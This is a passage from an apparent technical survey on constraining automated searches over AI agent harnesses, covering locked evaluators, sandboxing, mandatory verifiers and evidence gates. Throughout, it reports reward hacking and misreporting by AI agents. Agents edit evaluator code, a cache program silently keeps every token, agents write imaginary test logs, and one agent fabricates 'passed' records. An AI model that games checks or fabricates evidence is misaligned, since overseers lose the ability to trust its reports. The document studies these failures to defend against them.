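To keep later candidates from inheriting exploits, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a separate agent to read the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search may not use a flagged candidate as a parent, but exploits that the agent misses can still spread.

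Good behaviour can also be inherited. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive designs from one lineage on writing faster code for graphics processors, a task type the search had not used for selection. Later designs cheated in fewer of the 38 test cases, although the selection score did not measure cheating. The researchers could not tell which edits were responsible. This result weakens the claim that selecting by score always increases cheating, but it covers only how agents behave on new tasks. A design could cheat rarely on those tasks and still have been selected because it exploited the selection score.

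## Limiting what the search may change

Developers can rule out many of these exploits before a search starts by limiting what the search may change. They choose the language in which the search writes designs, and a design that the language cannot express never reaches the evaluator. They also decide whether the search may change the grading code, the task files, the model or the compute budget.

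### The language of designs

The most restrictive language is a fixed list of settings. Suppose the search may choose one to five rounds of review, put the tester before or after the reviewer, and pick one of four methods of checking the code. That gives 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 designs. All 40 contain a tester, a reviewer and a check, so no edit can lead to a team of two coders. A developer can also run all 40 and measure how far each one's score differs from its quality, which gives a value for the ε in the bound given earlier. Nobody can do that for unrestricted program code. The Berkeley list of seven editable aspects was much less restrictive, because the editing model wrote new code for each aspect instead of picking from a menu.

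A search limited to a fixed list cannot find anything the developer left off it. A set of allowed operations is less restrictive, because the search may apply steps such as "add an agent", "reword a prompt" or "redirect a message" in any order and any number of times. If the starting design has some property and every allowed operation preserves it, then by induction every design the search produces has it too.

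Leaving "remove agent" out of the allowed operations keeps the reviewer in the system through any number of edits, but a few redirected messages can still leave it with nothing to read. It would be better to require that every route from the task to the finished program pass through the reviewer, and to allow only operations that preserve this.

Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues' search for secure-coding harnesses, makes its changes through a set of operators. One edits tools, another writes skills, and another changes the control flow. Each has rules about the result. A new skill, for example, has to state when it applies, give a short procedure and include a worked example. It may not describe a default behaviour with an escape clause, because a skill of that form once fixed its target task but broke two unrelated ones. Still, the operators mostly limit which part of the system an edit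 changes. The control-flow operator may rewrite the workflow graph, so it can presumably remove a checking stage as well as add one.

A typed workflow graph can build the stronger property into the language. *MermaidFlow* (2025) describes a search over such graphs. It writes each workflow in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, and checks the graph before turning it into a program. Its main aim is to avoid workflows that fail to run, but types can also keep a check in place. Take an invented language with these rules:

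| Node | Takes | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | task or code | code |
| Verifier | code | checked code |
| Finish | checked code | final answer |

Two coders in a row produce code, which the finish node doesn't accept, so the program rejects the graph without running it. The search can include an operation that deletes nodes, as MermaidFlow does, because a graph that loses its only verifier fails the check.

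These rules cover only the verifier's inputs and outputs, so a verifier that marks all code as "checked" without reading it satisfies all of them.

### Keeping the surroundings fixed

The search must not be able to change the evaluator, as the earlier cases showed, or the questions in the task files. Its choice of model and compute budget should also be limited. A search that may switch to a stronger model, or call the same model ten times as often, will usually get better results without improving the design, and whoever deploys the system pays for the stronger model or extra calls on every run.

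A search can increase token use without cheating. On BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, Yu and colleagues' starting harness used about 31,900 tokens per task, and their evolved harness used about 63,100. Their search could change round counts and budgets and edit the layer that calls the model. Some of the score gain may therefore come from using about twice as many tokens, but probably not all of it, because the same evolved harness with a fixed pipeline used 58,200 tokens and did 10.7 points worse on tasks that had to be both correct and secure.

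### Re-checking every proof outside the agent

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, let agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The agents may change their workflow, prompts and tools. A "trusted runtime" outside the search handles verification, scoring and the choice of tasks. An attempt at a theorem goes roughly like this:

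1. Smoke tests confirm that the rewritten agent runs and returns output in the expected form. Passing them earns the agent an evaluation but no points.
2. The runtime copies the workspace and runs the agent there in a separate process. It never loads the agent's code into its own process, where that code could tamper with the runtime's functions.
3. The agent returns a claim of success, a proof, and a record of the lemmas and subgoals behind the proof. The runtime ignores the claim.
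4. The runtime rejects any proof that contains "sorry" or "admit", which are Lean's placeholders for a missing argument. It also rejects top-level commands, because an agent could use them to substitute an unrelated theorem.
5. It combines the proof with the original statement of the theorem and runs a trusted copy of Lean on the result.
6. It also checks the evidence for lemmas in the record, and an entry counts as solved only if Lean accepts that evidence.

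The runtime also protects its own files and the checker's settings. If it detects a change to them, it reverts or rejects the change and logs it.

Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1% for the best agent tested. This was a single run, and a hand-designed system using another model has reached 99.2% on the same benchmark. But Lean checked each proof outside the agent, so false claims of success can't explain the improvement.

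The task set in this system changes as the agents improve. Once the best agent solves more than 30% of the current tasks, the runtime retires up to six that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces them with similar tasks, or with harder ones if the best agent solves at least 70% at that level. The agents' results trigger the change, but only Lean-verified results count and the agents cannot edit the rules. So the tasks can change, as long as the search can't choose them freely.

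The boundary also blocked a legitimate idea that might have improved the agent. An agent labelled c22 built an index for looking up lemmas, but the index needed to start another program. The runtime forbids this, which presumably closes off many ways around it. The resulting error crashed nearly every task, and c22's score fell back to the starting agent's. Its descendant c23 removed the index and did even worse, solving 13.2% of the tasks.

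The time limit of 1,200 seconds per task also influenced the designs. The search tried agents that made more and more attempts to repair a failed proof. One that allowed 20 to 25 attempts solved only three of 76 tasks, fewer than agents with shorter repair loops, because its long prompts and error histories led to timeouts and cut-off answers.

### Checking and sealing each design

Most tasks have no checker as reliable as Lean. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses that protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. The researchers controlled what each harness contained before it ran and what it could access while it ran.

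The editing model submits a list of at most 256 file changes, and a controller applies them to a fresh copy of one parent. The controller then inspects the complete directory, which may hold up to 128 files and 4 MiB. It rejects any path that leads out of the directory. It also rejects links, because a harmless-looking file inside the package could point to a protected file outside it, and compiled bytecode, because it could contain instructions that never appear in the source.

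In some runs the controller also searches the source for names of benchmark items and for text copied from the attack templates. This would catch a design that memorised the test, though probably not one that paraphrased it. Finally, the controller makes the package read-only, so a design can't rewrite itself between tasks.

Each task runs in a separate process under two Linux features, Landlock and seccomp, which restrict the files a program can open and the system calls it can make. The design has no network access and no passwords, and it cannot start other processes. It can read its own package and Python's standard library. Wahi's agents copied expected answers from leftover files, which a design under these restrictions could not open.

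The design sends its model requests to the controller, which makes each call and subtracts it from an allowance of 16 calls per task. The design receives descriptions of its tools but not their code, and the benchmark program carries out the tool calls.

A planner, critic or verifier that the search adds to the design draws on the same 16 calls. This keeps comparisons fair, but each call used for checking leaves one fewer for the work itself. If the limit is tight, the search may drop a useful verifier just to save calls.

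The controller also never replaces a missing result with a favourable one. This rule would have kept Wahi's placeholder prompt from winning, because the prompt won on favourable ratings filled in for missing ones.

With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the selected harness cut successful attacks from 282 to 17 out of 560 and completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, up from 27. The experiments compare search methods but not levels of isolation, so they don't show how much of the improvement depended on the restrictions.

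### Reverting forbidden edits

Harmony Harness constrains the editing stage by restricting which folders each edit may change. Before an edit, a short model call with read-only access determines whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while it works. If it could, the edit belongs in the set of folders for general-purpose code. Otherwise, it belongs in the set for the current benchmark. The program uses this decision and the chosen operator to whitelist folders. For instance, an edit to a skill may write only to the skills and prompts folders in the chosen set.

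The program enforces the whitelist in the tools that write files and reverts changes to any file outside the whitelist, so a forbidden write doesn't persist even if the editing model ignores an instruction in its prompt.

The program protects scoring files separately by keeping a clean copy and restoring it after each edit. Unlike blocking changes, this doesn't require the developer to foresee every way of making them. But if the evaluator runs between the tampering and the restoration, the false score still enters the records. Yu and colleagues deliberately ran a test without this step or the container, and the result suggests that the precaution is worth having.

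Each new design then has to pass three checks before evaluation:

- Every module must load, and the interface that the evaluator uses must still be there.
- The harness must complete a short offline run with a scripted stand-in for the model, and pass its own tests.
- Every named test assertion in the parent must still exist in the new design, and function calls must match the functions they refer to.

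The rule about assertions exists because the search can edit the tests, and the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it. A design that fails the checks gets one repair attempt. The checks run in seconds to a few minutes without model calls, so they take little time and compute compared with a full evaluation.

### What locking the evaluator achieves and costs

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures how often agents edit an evaluator they can access. The agents edit and run machine-learning programs and report a test score, rather than searching over harness designs. The code that computes the score is in the same folder as the code they are meant to improve.

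Atinafu and Cohen tested agents on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. An agent could cheat by changing the evaluation code or by reading the test data during training. They compared four set-ups: neither locked, only the evaluation code locked, only the test data locked, and both locked. They locked the evaluation code by computing the score with a clean copy from outside the agent's folder, and locked the test data by refusing any attempt to read it during training.

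They first ran scripted attacks that always tried both routes, with 120 runs per set-up for each of two models. They then gave agents an ordinary instruction to improve the score, with 240 runs per set-up for each model. The table shows how often each kind of cheating succeeded.

| Set-up | Scripted: evaluator | Scripted: test data | Ordinary: evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing locked | 100% | 100% | 50% |
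| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks show that locking only the evaluator or only the test data does nothing to protect the other. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so locking the evaluator was enough for them. A developer who looked only at their behaviour might conclude that the test data needed no protection.

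The 0% for a locked evaluator is guaranteed by the setup, because the reported score no longer comes from the agent's copy of the evaluation code. The agent can still edit that copy, so the lock makes tampering useless but not necessarily rarer. The 50% for the unlocked evaluator is therefore more informative.

That figure may depend heavily on how the agent was built. It is the same for both models, and each set-up pools two types of agent in equal numbers, so one type may have edited the evaluation code in nearly every run and the other almost never. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are also small and old, so a current model might tamper less often or more skilfully. The study still shows that tampering can be common without any instruction to cheat.

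Locking the evaluator raised the ordinary agents' median running time by 25–31%. Locking both routes added about 2% in control runs where the agent made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted score calculations that active agents trigger. The relative slowdown should be much smaller in a search where running a design takes hours and scoring it takes seconds.

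Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that the lock on the test data is incomplete. Their program watches file access inside the agent's own process and can miss a read by another program that the agent starts. The bans on starting processes in the Lean system and *Evolution Under Fire* prevent such reads.

### A boundary that existed only in comments

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the project mentioned earlier, deals with language models' working memory, called the key-value (KV) cache. The cache holds data about each token, or piece of text, that the model has read. Each candidate program had one function that scored every token and another that selected the best k to keep, where k was the memory budget.

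Two of the early runs produced programs that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. They scored 95.6 on a long-text benchmark, and the model with its full cache scored 95.7. The small gap made the researchers suspicious, so they checked which tokens the programs kept and found that the programs had discarded none.

The cause was a few missing characters. The selection function called a routine that moves the k best tokens to the end of a list, and it should then have returned only the end of that list. An edit had dropped the instruction that cuts the list, so the function returned every token. The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions, but it didn't check how much of the cache was left. The researchers added one line to it:

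`assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget`

This check stops the evaluation if the number of kept tokens differs from the budget. With the missing cut restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 of the best existing method in the comparison.

In these early runs the search was allowed to edit the selection function, so even a perfectly enforced boundary would not have prevented the exploit. The researchers later moved the function outside the editable block and left only the scoring formula inside. They also listed the most useful measurements as required inputs, so that the editing model would see their names.

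The narrower set-up didn't hurt the search. One run of 500 iterations scored 90.1, compared with 73.4 for the original run from the wider starting program, both with 83% of the cache discarded. The smaller block or the visible inputs may explain the gain, but one run of each set-up is weak evidence.

A longer run then reproduced the exploit. OpenEvolve didn't enforce its markers, so the edit at iteration 1264 was able to remove the same cut from the selection function, which was now supposed to be fixed, and the score rose to 95.61. Earlier in the run, another structure outside the block had been reduced from 22 fields to five. The length check can't have been enforced in this run either, because a program that kept everything would have failed it.

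The researchers recommend naming the boundary in the prompt, rejecting any replacement that falls outside it, and checking the output. Rejecting outside edits protects all the fixed code, even from exploits nobody has thought of, while checking the output catches a program that keeps too many tokens, wherever the fault lies. Each takes little effort, so there is little reason not to use both.

### Hollow designs inside the boundary

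A design can stay within every limit on what the search may change and still do little useful work. CaMeL, a hand-built defence that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison, let through none of the 560 attacks but completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks. A search that scored only resistance to attack could produce such a harness without touching a protected file. Wang and colleagues therefore build only on harnesses that keep at least 80% of the starting harness's successes on each measure of useful work.

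The Lean agents had to record at least one claim, lemma or subgoal besides the main theorem for each proof. Some met this rule by entering the whole theorem again as a lemma. Agent c47 did considerably better, with 173 entries that Lean verified, but another 958 contained only a label. These empty entries did not affect the score, because Li and colleagues counted only the final proof. They could mislead an evaluator that reads transcripts, as the MAST judge does, because a list of named subgoals may look like careful work.

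A later agent, c52, still contained inherited code for breaking a theorem into smaller parts, but that code did not run on any of the 76 tasks. c52 would have satisfied a rule that required only that the code be present.

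## Requiring a verifier in every design

After their search cut the team to two coders, Cemri and colleagues recommended hard requirements such as "must include verification". A program can enforce that rule more or less strictly, and each version leaves a different gap.

| The rule | What the program inspects | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The design declares a verifier | A setting in the design's description | Two coders with the setting switched on |
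| The verifier is present and connected | The agents that will run and the routes between them | A team that releases its program after the verifier returned FAIL |
| The verdict decides release | The verdict, before any output leaves the system | A team whose verifier approves everything |

### A guardrail that accepts a design with no verifier

The first Berkeley post includes a sample function for rejecting bad designs. Without its comment, the function has two lines:

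```python
def violates_guardrails(design) -> bool:
    return not design.get("verification", {}).get("enabled", True)
```

Here `design` is a Python dictionary, which stores values under names. Python evaluates the second line in this order:

1. `design.get("verification", {})` looks up the design's entry for verification. If the design has no such entry, the result is an empty dictionary.
2. `.get("enabled", True)` looks up the "enabled" setting in that result. If the setting is missing, the answer is True.
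3. `not` reverses the answer, so True becomes False, meaning "no violation".

| The design's verification entry | Value found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `{"enabled": True}` | True | Accepted |
| `{"enabled": False}` | False | Rejected |
| `{}` | True (default) | Accepted |
| No entry at all | True (default) | Accepted |

The function therefore rejects a design that switches verification off but accepts one that deletes the verification entry. Its comment also lists merged verification, missing evidence and unlimited turns as violations, but the code doesn't check for any of them.

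Changing the default to False would catch the missing entry but would not connect the setting to the agents that run. In the two-coder run, the search changed the list of agents that the program hires, and a setting stored elsewhere could have stayed on throughout.

Cemri and colleagues offer this code as a "minimal, end-to-end template" for other developers, not as the code behind their experiment. The rest of the template is just as schematic, with an editing function that only attaches a random number to the design and a run function that returns fixed text. But a developer who copies it could easily miss the flaw, because the search would run without an error.

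### A stricter check

A check on the team itself might look like this:

```python
def violates_guardrails(design) -> bool:
    agents = design.get("agents", {})
    routes = design.get("routes", [])
    if fingerprint(agents.get("verifier")) != APPROVED:
        return True
    return route_exists(routes, "task", "output", without="verifier")
```

`fingerprint` computes a hash (a short code that changes if the content changes) from the verifier's program and prompt. `APPROVED` is the hash of the version the developer chose. The last line removes the verifier from the team and checks whether any route remains from the task to the output. If one does, work can bypass the verifier, so the function rejects the design.

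A team of two coders fails the fingerprint test, and so does a design with no entries. A team with the approved verifier on a side branch fails the route test. For these tests to work, the helper functions and the approved hash must be outside the search space. The program must also build the team from the same lists it checks. Otherwise, the search could submit one team and run another.

The program that runs the team then has to act on the verdict:

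```python
if verdict != "PASS":
    output = None
```

The check requires a PASS, so a crash or an empty reply also blocks the output. When its model call failed, the reviewer in the constrained Berkeley run instead passed any program with valid syntax. SimpleVerifier, the agent the search added in that run, returned PASS or FAIL as text, but nothing in the published code stops a program that got a FAIL.

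*VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, uses "authority" to mean that the controller enforces the verifier's verdict and the agent cannot treat it as advice.

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured the effect of a binding verdict in simulated retail customer-service tasks. Their verifier was the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages, and had no access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, and it cost less than a cent per task. The share of tasks that ended with an accepted wrong result fell from 57% to 21%.

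That is a large improvement for such a limited check. Still, only 76 of the 130 results it passed (58%) were correct, compared with 40% of all the results it examined. The verdict also came after the agent had acted, so a rejection did not reverse a refund on the wrong order. This matters less for a team that writes programs, because withholding a rejected program is usually enough.

### The locked verifier on olympiad problems

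The second Berkeley post describes a search that is not allowed to remove or bypass the system's verifier. Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues started from three agents that solve mathematics olympiad problems. A translator rewrote the problem in purely mathematical form, a reasoner solved it, and a verifier checked that the output followed a strict format.

In one experiment, OpenEvolve ran twice on 20 problems, for 50 iterations each time. One run scored designs by accuracy alone. The other used MAST failure marks, and the annotator (the model that assigns the marks) was also told whether the answer was correct. On 100 other problems, the design selected in the MAST run solved 33% and the design selected in the accuracy run solved 25%.

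The accuracy run mostly added hints to the reasoner's prompt, such as which remainder to report or whether to count points on a boundary. Hints like these may help with the 20 search problems and few others. The MAST run produced a pipeline of seven agents, including an "independent checker" that had to solve the problem again while ignoring all earlier arithmetic. Its prompt limited its output to a final answer, so it gave no verdict on the reasoner's work. It is closer to a second solver than to a verifier, and it would serve as a check only if a later agent compared the two answers.

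The evidence that the MAST design is better is weak. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.33 × 0.67/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. A 95% interval for the 8-point gap therefore runs from about −4.5 to 20.5 points. The post's own FAQ gives the gain as 6 points, without explaining the difference, and 6 points is less than one standard error.

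Both designs were tested on the same 100 problems, so a list of which problems each one solved would allow a more precise comparison. By an exact sign test, an 8-point gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the accuracy design solved no more than two problems that the MAST design missed. The designs are different enough that it probably solved more than two. No test on the 100 problems can account for luck in the search itself, because each method was run only once.

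The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the lock, because both runs had it. The FAQ calls the lock "crucial" and says it led to a useful new agent, the finalizer, which cuts the answer down to a single line before it reaches the verifier. Adding a finalizer is sensible when the verifier checks format. Measuring the lock's effect would take several runs with it and several without it, all scored the same way, and then a comparison of the selected designs on new problems.

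The post also doesn't explain how the program enforced the lock. Edits were supposed to stay within a "mutable block", so the verifier was presumably outside it. In the cache project, OpenEvolve did not always enforce that boundary.

### A score that can prefer a wrong answer

Kadakia and colleagues publish the formula that they found most stable:

score = 1 / (1 + n), multiplied by 1.2 if the answer is correct

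where n is, as before, the number of marked failures. An optional penalty takes off 0.01 for each agent beyond four, so a team of seven loses 0.03. Without the penalty, the scores are as follows.

| Marked failures | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A wrong answer with no marked failures scores 1.0, while a correct answer with one marked failure scores 0.6. In most runs, the bonus for a correct answer is too small to offset even one extra failure mark. A correct answer with one more mark than a wrong answer scores higher only if the wrong answer has at least five.

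This is why it matters that the annotator is given the result. An annotator that sees only the transcript may find nothing wrong with a well-organised solution that reaches the wrong number. If it is told that the number is wrong, it has a reason to look for the mistake, and a single mark lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5. Kadakia and colleagues say that without this information the search can drift toward designs that follow the format's rules but solve no more problems.

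However, the published code does not guarantee that a wrong answer gets a failure mark. If the annotator knows that the answer is wrong but can't find the error, the design still gets 1.0. Adding 1 for a correct answer, instead of multiplying by 1.2, would fix this, because every right answer would score above 1 and every wrong one at most 1. The failure marks would still rank designs within each group.

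The scoring function also receives a value called `verified` but never uses it, so a run gets the same score whether the verifier approved or rejected it. No other step in the template discards rejected runs. If a developer copies the template, the verifier's rejections have no effect unless the starting program already enforces them.

### Verifiers that approve almost everything

A binding verdict can itself lead the search to weaken the verifier if the evaluator counts only the correct results that a system releases. In the retail study, releasing everything would give 92 correct results out of 229, or 40%. The verifier lowers the count to 76, or 33%, because it withholds 16 correct results and the score doesn't reward stopping 83 wrong ones. A search would therefore gain 7 points by making the verifier always answer PASS, and the design would still have a connected verifier with a binding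 verdict. Subtracting points for each wrong result that the system releases can remove this incentive.

Even verifiers that no search has modified can be very lenient. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used file permissions to separate three roles. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote the code, and a verifier could read the requirements and the executor's records but could not edit the code or run commands. Only the verifier could write the file with the final verdict.

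When these verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed a fixed set of automatic checks, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. In another 942 cases, the verifier gave no verdict. Counting those as rejections, as the code above does, lowers the approval rate to 22.3%, but much of the protection would then come from verifiers failing to answer.

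Kim and colleagues examined 384 false approvals. Some verifiers approved without opening the executor's records. Others repeated the executor's claim that the work was finished and never compared the work with the requirements. Some tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it, and this happened 3.6 times more often when only prompts separated the roles. File permissions can therefore keep a verifier in its role, but they can't make it check carefully.

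In a separate test on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. All the agents in that test ran on Gemini-3 Flash, the model that approved the most bad work, so the result may be weak evidence about better verifiers. But it shows that a search could improve the work, as judged by a fair measure, by deleting a verifier. In that case, a rule requiring the verifier would do harm.

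A good verifier can also fail when the tool output it reads is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) studied formatters, the code that turns a tool's raw result into text for the agent. The study kept a false answer fixed and changed only the formatter's wording. Verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 cases when the wording was misleading about the result's scope, completeness or uncertainty, and in none of the 90 when the wording was clear.

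A search that is allowed to edit tools can make such a change without touching the verifier, and the stricter check's fingerprint would still match. The lock should therefore also cover the evidence the verifier receives. In a follow-up on 46 false answers, verifiers rejected all 46 only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct, rather than whether the tool output supported it.

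Mandatory review of the edits themselves has a similar weakness. In *HarnessX* (2026), a model called the Critic reviews every harness edit before fixed checks decide whether to accept it. On one set of telecom support tasks, five consecutive rounds of edits each added a reminder to the instructions. The Critic warned about the pattern but approved a sixth reminder because the earlier ones had mostly worked as predicted. The new reminder conflicted with the old ones, and the share of tasks handled correctly fell from 94.7% to 80.7%.

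### Testing a verifier with planted faults

The direct way to find a verifier that approves everything is to give it work that is known to be bad. For a team that writes tic-tac-toe, a developer could prepare four programs:

- one that works
- one that misses wins on one diagonal
- one that lets a player take an occupied square
- one that declares a draw a move too early

A useful verifier approves the working program and rejects the other three. SimpleVerifier never runs the code, so it would approve all four if their tests had the right form. It would catch a syntax error, so a developer who tested it only with planted syntax errors would conclude that it worked well.

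Testing with more faults also makes an unreliable verifier less likely to catch them all. A verifier that misses one fault in ten has a 35% chance of catching all of 10 faults, but a 4% chance of catching all of 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

A search program can run this test on every new design and reject any whose verifier fails. Unlike the fingerprint, which freezes the verifier, this test lets the search improve the verifier as long as it keeps catching faults. The developer must keep the planted faults out of the search's reach and should replace them from time to time, or the search may produce a verifier that recognises only those faults.

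*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a version of this for automatically generated verifiers. Each verifier must distinguish the untouched starting state from a correctly finished one. It must also reject a faulty example made for each condition it checks. The second requirement would expose a verifier in which only one of five checks works.

Tests with planted faults have revealed serious gaps in what verifiers catch. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) changed values partway through computer tasks that span several applications, 17,857 times in one run. Verifiers caught 5,534 of the changes. They missed another 6,394 that altered the final result, which the researchers could identify only by comparing it with a known correct result. The remaining 5,929 triggered no verifier, but the final result still matched the correct one, so many of them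 may have been harmless. Excluding those, the verifiers caught 46%.

One reason is that 76 of the 135 final verifiers referred only to values that the run had computed, so they tested only whether those values were consistent with each other. If an agent copies a wrong price into a spreadsheet and then totals it correctly, such a verifier does not detect the error.

Ordinary code can find faults much better than a language model when the faults are something code can calculate. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave a fixed program and two language-model judges the same evidence about research claims, with 553 planted faults. The program found all 553. The judges found 342 and 319, and giving one of them a calculator did not help much because that judge rarely used the result. The program presumably got a perfect score because the chosen faults suited it, but the judges still missed about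 40% of them, even though finding them required no judgement.

A test with only bad work has its own loophole, since a verifier that rejects everything would pass it. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that this is common among verifiers written by language models. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of 222 verifiers rejected every case they received, good or bad, and these accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections. The benchmark therefore uses a score that gives zero to any verifier with a constant verdict. A simple score with that property is

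share of good work approved + share of bad work rejected − 1

It gives 1 to a perfect verifier and 0 to one that always approves or always rejects. The retail verifier gets about 0.43.

Missing verdicts can distort any of these figures. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a report whose pass rate counted only checks that had returned a result, so a check that stopped running dropped out of the total without lowering the rate. The project's operator tested checks by deliberately recreating a failure and confirming that the right check failed, which would also reveal a check that no longer runs.

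Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Testing with artificial faults concealed some of the reviewers' misses, so the paper recommends using real defects where possible. For an agent team, a developer could collect real defects from programs that earlier designs got wrong. A high score on planted faults is then only a minimum requirement, though failing to reach it is a good reason to reject the verifier.

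### Guards against failures that never happen

A search that is allowed to add checks can add useless ones. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small board game. A language model read records of games and chose from a menu of guards, pieces of code that repair or block bad moves. One guard blocked a kind of illegal move that the game could not produce.

Five models each made 12 attempts per condition, always with records in which every move was legal. When the records had no notable pattern, none of the 60 attempts added the useless guard. When some games happened to repeat a square, which resembles a rule in familiar board games, 15 of the 60 attempts added it, and the models cited violations that had not occurred. One model accounted for 11 of the 15, so the rate may differ a lot for other models. Adding a sentence that said the rules were complete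 reduced the number to zero, as did changing the instruction so that it no longer assumed there were failures to fix.

Removing such a guard from a design does not change the score, so selecting designs by score does not favor removing it. Wang and colleagues also ran a loop that never removed a guard and accepted any edit that did not lower the score. After four rounds, 11 of 60 designs contained the useless guard.

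A verifier that approves everything can persist for the same reason if it has no effect on the score. The planted-fault test catches this verifier but not the useless guard, which does block an illegal move when the researchers insert one by hand. To find the useless guard, a developer has to check whether the fault ever occurs on its own.

Wang and colleagues credited a new guard only if the model cited a game with a real failure and a fixed program confirmed that the guard removed that failure. Under that rule, all 60 designs acquired the two guards that fixed real failures, and none acquired the useless one. Because the researchers had written the game, the program could confirm failures exactly, but most tasks have no check that precise.

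## Evidence gates and test execution

An evidence gate blocks a step, a claim or a design until a specified record exists. One example is the rule that kept the useless guard out of the board-game designs, which blocked the claim that a guard prevented a real failure until there was a record of a game in which that failure had happened.

A developer who sets up a gate has five questions to answer. For a team that writes tic-tac-toe, the answers might be these:

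| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which claim does the gate guard? | "The program is finished" |
| Which record does it demand? | A log of a test run on the current version |
| Who produces the record? | A test runner that the agents cannot edit |
| Who checks it? | Ordinary code outside the team |
| What happens on failure? | The program goes back to the coder with the log |

In designing an evidence gate, the easiest choice to get wrong is who produces the test record. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote imaginary test results that looked like a test log. A gate that accepts any text resembling a log would have accepted those results.

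A gate can be inside the agent system or on the search. A gate inside the system runs on every task, including after deployment, and stops the agents from declaring their work done without a test log. Because this gate is part of the design, the search can weaken it unless the developer keeps it outside the search space. A gate on the search runs when the search proposes an edit, and it rejects or later reverts edits that lack evidence. It does not stop the finished system from releasing untested work to users.

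Cemri and colleagues list evidence gates and test execution among the hard requirements a search needs. They set their first search to "require evidence" but do not explain what counted as evidence. Judging by the checker this search produced, the evidence was not a test run.

### A gate that never runs the tests

That checker, SimpleVerifier, is easy to satisfy, although a comment in its code describes it as "strong verification". The test file must have valid syntax, contain either an assertion or a function whose name starts with `test_`, and mention a function from the program. The program function's name can appear in a comment or as part of a longer word.

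Take a program that should add two numbers, and a test for it:

```python
def add(a, b):
    return a - b
```

```python
def test_add():
    pass
```

SimpleVerifier returns PASS even though the program subtracts and the test does nothing, because both files parse, the test's name starts with `test_`, and that name contains "add". It also adds the note "tests_syntax_and_asserts: ok", although the test file contains no assertion.

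Running this test would not help, because an empty test always passes. The developer also needs a test that can fail:

```python
def test_add():
    assert add(2, 3) == 5
```

The faulty program returns −1 for `add(2, 3)`, so a test runner reports a failure. SimpleVerifier still returns PASS because it never runs the file. The fault shows up only if the test is meaningful and something runs it:

| | Gate inspects the test | Gate runs the test |
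|---|---|---|
| Empty test | PASS | PASS |
| Test that expects 5 | PASS | FAIL |

A gate that runs tests can be short:

```python
def finish(program):
    result = run_tests(program, FIXED_TESTS, timeout=60)
    if result.passed < len(FIXED_TESTS):
        return send_back(result.log)
    return release(program)
```

The function takes only the program as input, so an agent cannot pass it a log. It compares the number of passes with the number of tests, so a run that crashes or finds no tests counts as a failure. The time limit prevents a game that waits for a player's move from blocking the gate forever. `run_tests` and `FIXED_TESTS` have to be outside the search space.

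The scoring in the Berkeley search did little to favor such a gate. The score came from a model that read transcripts, and that model may treat a PASS line as evidence whether or not the program works. Real test runs would have put error messages into the transcript, and some of those might have lowered the design's score. Cemri and colleagues value SimpleVerifier as a low-compute way to catch problems before a compute-heavy review by a language model, but in their pipeline it runs after the reviewer.

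### Taking the record out of the agent's hands

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a program that controls what coding agents may add to a software project. The program had to deal with agents that faked their test results, though it does not search over agent designs. Agents built on Claude, Gemini and Codex used it to write Nidus itself, a system of 100,000 lines. A central program called the kernel checks each change against the project's current rules before saving it.

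During development, one agent submitted records with the status "passed" for features it had never tested. It gave "governance-audit" as the source of the result. Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence. The defence has three parts:

1. The kernel accepts a record only if its source is on an approved list, which includes the project's own test gate, its build pipeline and human reviewers.
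2. Every record must contain a hash of the test files, which the server computes.
3. A single tool, `run_evidence_gate`, runs the tests, computes the hash and submits the record in one step.

The approved list would give little protection by itself, since an agent could write an approved name in the field. The hash is harder to fake because the agent does not supply it, but it only identifies the test files and would be the same if nobody had run them. The combined tool solves this by making a test run the only way to create a record. The kernel requires only a registered source and a hash, so the protection fails if an agent finds another way to write a record.

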